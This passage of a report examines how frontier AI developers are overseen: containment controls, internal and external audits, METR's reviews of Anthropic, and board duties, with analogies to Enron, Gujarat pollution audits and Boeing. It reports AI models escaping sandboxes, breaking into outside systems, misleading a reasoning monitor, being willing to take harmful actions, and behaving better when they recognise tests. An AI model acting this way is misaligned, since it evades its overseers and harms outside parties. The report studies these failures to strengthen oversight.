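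OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls now in place. Frontier training runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually try to break the containment. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

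Thirty-five seconds is impressive, but it measures only part of the delay that matters:

total delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop.

It took more than two months to notice the false police tip, but only a moment to send the form. With the OpenAI emails, the obstacle was the decision. An automatic stop shortens the time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and act, but only when the monitor detects it.

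OpenAI has at least been looking for ways its new containment might fail. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's attacking models found ways out of strengthened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is much better for the company to find these holes than for a model in training to find them. The findings also show why controls that seem sound in design need to be tested by attacking them.

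OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star". Writing such a document would have forced someone to address the two employees' complaint about monitoring, though that person could still have given the wrong answer.

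Anthropic tested its fixes against its past break-ins. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying case because it was misled by the model's written reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In a replica of one such test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still far too often to do without the monitors.

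### Disclosure as evidence that controls work

In the companies' defense, outsiders know most of this because the companies told them. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own files. The victims it reached had noticed nothing, and it published findings that made it look bad. A company with no working controls would have found much less to disclose.

This counts against the idea that developers simply hide their failures. But it shows that Anthropic can investigate, not that its controls worked at the time. No alarm led Anthropic to stop any of the four break-ins or the false tip while they were happening. It started looking because a competitor, OpenAI, had confessed in July, and it found the January case because an outside reviewer needed records. Without OpenAI's disclosure, some of these incidents might still be unknown.

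The known incidents are also an incomplete sample, because a developer can disclose only the incidents it detects. Five disclosures could mean that it had five incidents and caught them all, or that it had 50 and caught only five. A developer that improves its monitoring will therefore seem to be having more incidents, at least for a while.

Having two searches helps a little, because their overlap gives a rough estimate of the total:

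(found by the first search × found by the second) ÷ found by both.

Anthropic's first search found three break-ins, and its September search found four, including the same three. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which suggests that none is missing. This formula assumes that the searches were independent, but they weren't, because both relied on AI to examine transcripts. Both could therefore have missed the same kind of incident, and neither could find something that the transcripts did not record. The estimate is also fragile because there are so few cases. Still, a search of 481 million transcripts is decent evidence that Anthropic does not have dozens of similar break-ins in its files. It is weaker evidence about lesser misbehaviour, since the company disclosed the police tip a month after reporting on that search.

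Comparing companies is even harder. According to 杨, OpenAI has had the most incidents that its own staff classed as concerning, with more than a dozen. That may reflect worse models, worse controls or more thorough reporting. 杨 also names Google, Meta and Anthropic but not xAI, and outsiders can't tell whether xAI has had no such incidents or hasn't found them.

### What internal audit would add

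Part of the remedy may be a team that checks whether the controls work before an accident happens. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers should adopt the kind of internal audit that other industries already use. Schuett says such a team could identify ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

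Each benefit corresponds to something that went wrong in 2026. An auditor who listed every place where Anthropic's models ran would have found Irregular's environments and could have asked who checked the network settings. Directors who heard from such an auditor would not have had to rely on management's account of the sandboxes. The two OpenAI employees could have taken their concern to someone with a direct route to the board.

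Schuett also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the individuals involved can recognise bad practices. The OpenAI case makes capture the most serious of these worries. Executives who put a release date ahead of monitoring would have had the same reason to discourage an internal auditor from raising the matter, and they would have had more influence over an employee's career than over an outsider's.

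The evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and one finds that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. But the associations may exist only because well-run companies are more likely to have both good auditors and good controls. Schuett calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient, and the evidence supports roughly that claim.

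### How to set up an internal audit team

How useful such a team would be depends largely on how the company sets it up. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines four choices about that setup.

The first is scope. Auditors can examine the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, or the governance of the company. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive, slow down releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of systems such as access controls and monitoring last longer, and much of the work needs ordinary computer security skills. Governance audits are the cheapest and last the longest. An audit of systems could have found Anthropic's open connection without a specialist in AI behaviour. Only a governance audit would have examined how OpenAI's executives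 handled warnings. Neither kind of audit would have detected Claude's habit of explaining away evidence.

A company must also decide who does the work. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but may lack independence, while a fully outsourced team is more independent but takes secrets outside the company. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief auditor on staff brings in outside specialists. This would let the company restrict its most sensitive material to a few people. Outside help doesn't guarantee safety, though. Gomez and colleagues list Irregular's assessments of hacking ability among the outside checks that developers already used, and Anthropic's break-ins began in Irregular's environments.

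Annual audits would be too infrequent for some controls. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between yearly audits. Like Brundage and colleagues, they recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. Auditors could check every few months that the company verifies each sandbox before use, while engineers and automated monitors do the verification.

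Internal auditors' access to technical evidence may matter most. An auditor who read only company policies and organisation charts would have concluded that Anthropic's hacking tests had no internet connection. The instructions given to Claude contained the same claim. Only technical evidence, such as network logs, would have shown that it was false. Giving auditors this access carries a security risk, which a company can limit much as it can for outside auditors.

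It is unclear which frontier developers have a team like this. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about governance and controls across a whole AI company. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice are expected to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage the gravest risks, but they can decide who provides it. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia probably have internal auditors, as companies listed on a stock exchange usually do. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and will probably need them too. It is unclear whether such auditors examine AI safety. Anthropic's reports of 30 July and 31 August describe the work of engineers, automated monitors, testing partners and an outside evaluator, but don't mention an internal audit team.

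## Can external auditors be independent and see enough?

Companies often pay the external auditors who examine them. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in western India, where economists changed who paid the auditors and measured the effects.

### Who pays: an experiment in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to undergo a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor measures what the factory releases and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board, which can shut the factory down. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement.

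The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor.
- The fee was the same for every audit, and high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Technicians went back to some factories soon afterwards and repeated the readings, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on its accuracy.

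Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so incompetence can't have been the main problem.

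The factories' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely factories differ from one another), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The improvement was modest, but the experiment changed only the auditing, not the pollution limits or the penalties.

The four changes were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. If an AI developer paid its auditor through a central fund but still chose the auditor and allowed no back-checks, it could not expect an 80% improvement.

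Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy, and the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would provide it. Random assignment is harder with so few qualified auditors, but an official could choose the auditor instead, since what matters is that the developer doesn't. A flat fee could backfire because audits of frontier developers vary more than factory audits. An auditor who finds something odd in a developer's logs may need another month, and a flat fee would reward them for stopping early. A daily rate set by the fund would be better.

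Back-checks, in which a second team repeats the first team's test, depend on having something to measure. Two honest technicians measuring emissions from the same chimney should get roughly the same number, and the law sets a limit on that number. Some AI controls can be checked in the same way. For example, a second team can try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox to see whether the first team's answer was right. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would resist human control, and no legal limit to compare the result with.

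Back-checks are also more likely to catch a dishonest auditor when there are many readings. If technicians repeat one reading in five at random, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 11% chance of going undetected (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). If checkers re-examined one report in five, an auditor who writes one misleading report a year would go undetected 80% of the time. For AI, checkers would therefore need to repeat parts of every audit.

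### Enron and the supervision of auditors

Financial auditors have had the same conflict of interest for much longer. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The following month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, Andersen removed him from work on the client.

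The consulting work roughly doubled what Andersen stood to lose by offending Enron. But it can't be the whole explanation, because $25 million a year for the audit alone would have been a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and requires the partner in charge to be replaced after five years. These rules reduce the auditor's conflict of interest, since independent directors have less to hide than managers, but the company still pays for the audit.

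The Act also ended the profession's supervision of itself, in which big accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte had reviewed Andersen in 2001, and its favourable report came out about a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Congress replaced these reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which public companies and brokers fund through compulsory fees.

The Board's inspectors choose audits and read the auditors' working papers. In 2024 they found that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors look for risky audits, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, auditors fell short even though their firms had detailed standards and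 long experience, and knew that their audits might be inspected.

This is good evidence that auditors need somebody to check them. Andersen's rival missed what was wrong, and inspectors keep finding faults that clients and investors had not noticed. It is weaker evidence that supervision cures the faults, since fault rates are still high two decades later. Auditors may also try to evade the supervisor. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would face the same danger, probably to a greater degree, because far fewer people have the necessary skills.

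### How METR's terms changed

AI has no such supervisor yet, so the reviewer and the company negotiate the terms of each review. METR, the nonprofit whose request for records led Anthropic to discover its January break-in, reviewed the company several times in 2026 on quite different terms.

METR (2026) drafted a September summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities and approved the final text, but Anthropic could edit it in between. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, examined the company's assessment of misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers disclosed that they had worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none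 of their conclusions.

By then Anthropic had announced better terms, promising a METR team access like an employee's in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff moved into the company's offices, with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions.

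A veto can do harm even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a finding to get it published. There is little sign that METR softened its findings. In May METR (2026) publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it criticised a staff survey's sample size and question framing. Anthropic then gave METR more access, which is encouraging, though another company might have looked for a friendlier reviewer.

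### What METR saw in the autumn

METR's largest assessment was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, a company's AI could improve faster than anyone, including the company, can check it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the question from 12 August to 29 October, or a little over half a year's work for one person. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, training measurements, computing use in each area of research, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

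Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4.

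METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run to finish.

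### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to a conclusion. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

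The redactions matter because a reader who has only the public index can't easily tell 1.1 from 2.9. METR preferred a figure of about two partly because of information readers can't see, and it acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

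Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their AI research. This is a serious argument, because publishing such details would worsen the risk METR was investigating. But Anthropic would want to keep them from competitors even if there were no risk, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

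An audit report can avoid heavy redaction. METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The pilot examined whether AI agents might escape control inside the companies, which may have involved fewer trade secrets. If so, redactions will be heaviest where an auditor looks most closely at how a company builds its models.

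In September, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a good investigation from a bad one, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Publishing the evidence also lets scientists outside the companies form their own views and lets developers copy one another's precautions. METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard, through no obvious fault of METR's.

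The company does not have to decide alone what stays secret. An official or a second auditor with no stake in the competition could read the full report in confidence and check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the report. Outside scientists still could not check the work, but at least someone else would have checked it.

### A true statement that left something out

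METR also reviewed Anthropic's public claim in August that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was more hesitant. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

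A verifier would have found the public statement accurate, since the central estimate of 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the company was some way from two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It could make this criticism only because it had read both versions. A reviewer who saw only the public report would probably have missed the difference.

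The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. If Anthropic really is working twice as fast, it made about seven and a half months of progress at the old pace in that time. A correct opinion about July's models may therefore be of little use by November, whereas a yearly financial audit can be late without much harm because last year's accounts do not change.

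### Unpaid and paid evaluators

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). This avoids Andersen's main problem. But several developers give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for AI use, and METR uses these for its evaluations, research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both, which would make much of METR's work harder.

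Relying on donations also limits how much an evaluator can do. By contrast, in Anthropic's other large arrangement, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for evaluation inside AI developers. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the testing of models and their safeguards.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said when announcing this arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month after the announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.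 Accenture does not appear to fully meet that standard.

Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, so it depends on them less than a small specialist would. As a large customer, it also has good reason to want to know whether Claude is safe. But if Faculty's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, the finding would embarrass colleagues who had recommended it to clients. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses a similar conflict of interest by restricting what auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

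Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem, and no pooled fund exists for it to use. But it could let someone else choose the evaluator and set the fee. It could also commit to several years of funding that it cannot cut off after a critical report, which would remove much of the pressure without any new law.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may mislead even a perfectly independent auditor. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A model that behaves better under test than in ordinary use could pass an honest audit and still be dangerous. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

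As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations where it has the chance, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor would see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 tests. Running more tests of the same kind would help only a little, because the auditor would still underestimate the rate of misbehaviour tenfold.

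Mistaking reality for a test is also dangerous. In Anthropic's break-ins, the models treated the real internet as part of an exercise. A model that can't reliably tell tests from reality may behave too well in tests and too recklessly in real use.

Giving auditors access like an employee's is a partial answer, because they can read records of a model's ordinary work instead of staging tests. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also expects evaluators to observe models during training and question staff directly. But the records must be complete, and someone has to find the few worrying ones among millions. If the auditor uses an AI model to search them, as Anthropic did, the auditor will miss whatever that model misses.

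### Whether methods keep pace

Auditors are also running out of tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

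Auditors have become more dependent on the companies they audit. METR relied mainly on its own tests in June. In September it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own. The November assessment rested on company records and interviews. Relying on these was probably the right choice, since internal data can reveal things no outside test would. But a company can withhold a record more easily than it can stop an auditor from designing a test.

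Cotra doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet. Developers' claims about keeping control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and a model may do well on a behaviour test only because training taught it to pass. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and looking for evidence. That seems right for investigating whether a model might resist control. But Cotra's view is too pessimistic about ordinary safeguards, because an auditor can already check whether a sandbox is sealed or whether an alarm reaches someone at night.

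Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would make back-checks possible for AI. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but it also knows from OpenAI's break-in how a failed control can harm an outsider.

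### A checklist for any audit

Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to know before trusting an external audit of an AI developer.

| | Gujarat's new system | Audits of US public companies | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | A committee of independent directors | Anthropic, if METR agrees | Anthropic, if Accenture agrees |
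| Who pays? | A central fund | The company | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What does the auditor see? | Emissions, measured on site | The accounts and the evidence behind them | Extensive internal data, though Anthropic can decline requests | Access like an employee's, with no agreed standard |
| Who may publish? | The auditor reports to the regulator | The auditor's opinion is public | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | No agreed standard |
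| Who can act on it? | The regulator, which can close the factory | Directors, investors and regulators | Anthropic | Anthropic |

An auditor's strength in one area, such as independence, does not make up for weakness in another, such as disclosure. METR's funding creates fewer conflicts of interest than that of almost any financial auditor, but its readers see much less of the evidence than METR would like. Accenture has far more staff and may see a great deal, but it has more reasons to soften its criticism.

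The payment problem has a known remedy, and the main obstacle is that nobody has set up the fund. Secrecy is harder to deal with because some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. At a minimum, an auditor should have the right to disclose every important redaction, as METR did, and to give the full report to somebody outside the company. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials request that report.

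Factories in Gujarat polluted less after their auditors began reporting more truthfully, probably because the reports went to officials who could close the factories. METR said publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold, but METR could not make the company respond.

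## Do boards of directors act on safety risks?

When an auditor can't make a company respond, the decision falls to the executives and, above them, the board of directors. Directors can overrule anyone else in the company, which is presumably why the White House accord relies on a board committee. Whether directors use that power for safety depends partly on their legal duties and partly on who can replace them.

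### The duty to oversee

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what American directors must do. The rule on oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments over illegal payments to doctors. The court approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but it wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal violations reaches them.

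Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court set out when directors are liable. Shareholders must show that the directors either

- utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or
- set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

The company in that case, the bank AmSouth, had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff did not report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because they had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed.

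Both routes require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The law firm Goodwin (2019) explains that shareholders have to prove that directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignored red flags. Delaware allows companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. They can't excuse disloyalty, which under *Stone* includes knowingly neglecting oversight.

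Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether the company sues. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must usually show, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter fairly. Mondaq (2021) reported that the judge in the Boeing case described below called oversight claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win a judgment.

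### Blue Bell and Boeing

Before 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, few such claims survived in court. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three customers died, and the company had to recall everything it made, close its factories for months and raise emergency money. Managers had received test reports showing listeria in some plants, but there was no record that the board had discussed them.

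The shareholder got these facts by using a legal right to inspect company records. The records showed that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to report on food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court let it go ahead. According to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, the court said directors must make a good faith effort, "i.e., try", to set up a reasonable board-level system for monitoring and compliance.

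Blue Bell's directors argued that they did not need a board-level system for monitoring food safety because government inspectors already visited the factories. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes how the court rejected this argument. A company can satisfy its inspectors while its directors know nothing about the risk, so in Delaware government inspections do not relieve the board of its duty to monitor that risk.

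The Boeing case followed two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2021 the court allowed most of the claims against the directors to proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), shareholders had alleged in enough detail for the case to proceed that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored red flags between the two crashes. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

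Both courts decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to bad faith, and neither found the directors liable. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The crashes had cost Boeing about $22.5 billion by 2020, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, so the settlement recovered about 1% of the loss. The money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. The victims' families had to bring their own claims against the company.

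Shareholders sued again after a panel came off a Boeing aircraft in flight in January 2024. This time the same judge dismissed the case, on 13 August 2026, largely because board records contained detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, and management's responses to them. Shareholders had argued that so many reports of problems were themselves a red flag. The judge agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", as Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026) recount in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. They are partners at the firm that represented Boeing and its directors, and naturally stress how far the ruling protects boards.

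Boeing's board was probably better informed in 2024 than in 2018, and the earlier shareholder lawsuit over the 737 MAX crashes may be one reason. If so, the legal duty to oversee safety did change what directors did, but a door panel still came off one of the company's planes in January 2024. Fear of a lawsuit gives directors a strong reason to ask for reports and keep minutes, but much less reason to spend money fixing the problems those reports reveal.

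### Applying the duty to an AI developer

If a developer's board had never discussed whether its sandboxes were secure, and a model escaped from one and did damage that cost the company billions, shareholders would have a case much like the one Blue Bell's shareholders brought. Anthropic and OpenAI make little besides AI, as Blue Bell made little besides ice cream, so their directors would struggle to argue that controlling models was a minor matter. Directors of Google's parent, Alphabet, could more plausibly say that it was one serious risk among many.

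Suppose the board received a quarterly report on the company's sandboxes, asked questions and accepted management's plan to fix the worst ones the next year. If a model escaped in the meantime, the directors would probably not be held liable, even if most experts thought the plan far too slow. Nelles and colleagues note that the court distinguishes between obeying the law and judging business risks. Courts defer to directors' judgement unless there is evidence that the directors knowingly broke the law or disregarded clear warnings of a disaster.

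A board that lets an aircraft maker break a safety regulation has knowingly allowed a violation. Few laws specify how safe a frontier AI model has to be, so a board that approves a weak sandbox may have broken no rule. Thin regulation therefore leaves directors freer to take risks, and stricter AI laws would also strengthen their duty of oversight.

Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so in the sandbox case the firm whose server the model entered could not sue under it, however badly the directors had behaved. Shareholders rarely sue until the company has lost money. If an escape harmed thousands of strangers but did not lower the share price, shareholders would have little to recover.

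Not every AI developer has to answer to Delaware's courts. Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are incorporated in Delaware, although Meta reportedly considered moving to Texas in 2025. xAI's parent, SpaceX, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that shareholders must hold before they can sue on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be $30 billion of shares.

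### How the boards compare

| | Safety committee | Who controls the board | Stated power to delay a release | Public-benefit duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, whose chair is not on the commercial board | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | Yes, the committee can halt a release | Yes |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee, with two outside directors in October 2026 | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' votes normally decide the rest | Only the board's general authority | Yes |
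| Alphabet | Audit committee has traditionally overseen risk | The two founders hold roughly half the votes | Only the board's general authority | No |
| Meta | Audit committee has traditionally overseen risk | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Only the board's general authority | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Unclear | Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Only the board's general authority | No |

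Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX may already have set up a new committee in response to the accord, but they did not promise to announce one. Any such committee would work under a founder who can probably replace its members. If Meta's directors voted to postpone a model against Zuckerberg's wishes, the decision would stand only as long as he tolerated it.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ legally from the other companies mainly in their directors' duties. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner (ABC News' *Anthropic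 promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

Public benefit corporation status lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but hardly anyone can make them do it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, and in a listed company they need to hold about $2 million of shares between them. Anthropic cited this lack of direct accountability as a reason for adding another safeguard. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

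### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's safeguards have more legal force because two state governments bargained for them. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware consented only on the condition that it make a set of commitments.

The most important commitment concerns the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). On safety and security, directors of the commercial company must also consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. If OpenAI broke these commitments, a public official could take it to court, which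 nobody can do under the accord.

But the committee has to decide to step in. Stokel-Walker writes that an internal advisory group normally assesses each model, and then Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe to release. The committee had these powers in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Its power to halt releases did not help because the model was still inside the company. It could have required better monitoring beforehand, but only if it knew about the gap that two employees had reported to executives.

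Some of the committee's members are more independent than others. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company, in which the Foundation holds a 26% stake. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, also serves only on that board, although he attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. Both are unusually well qualified to understand a technical warning.

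### Anthropic's trust and its founders

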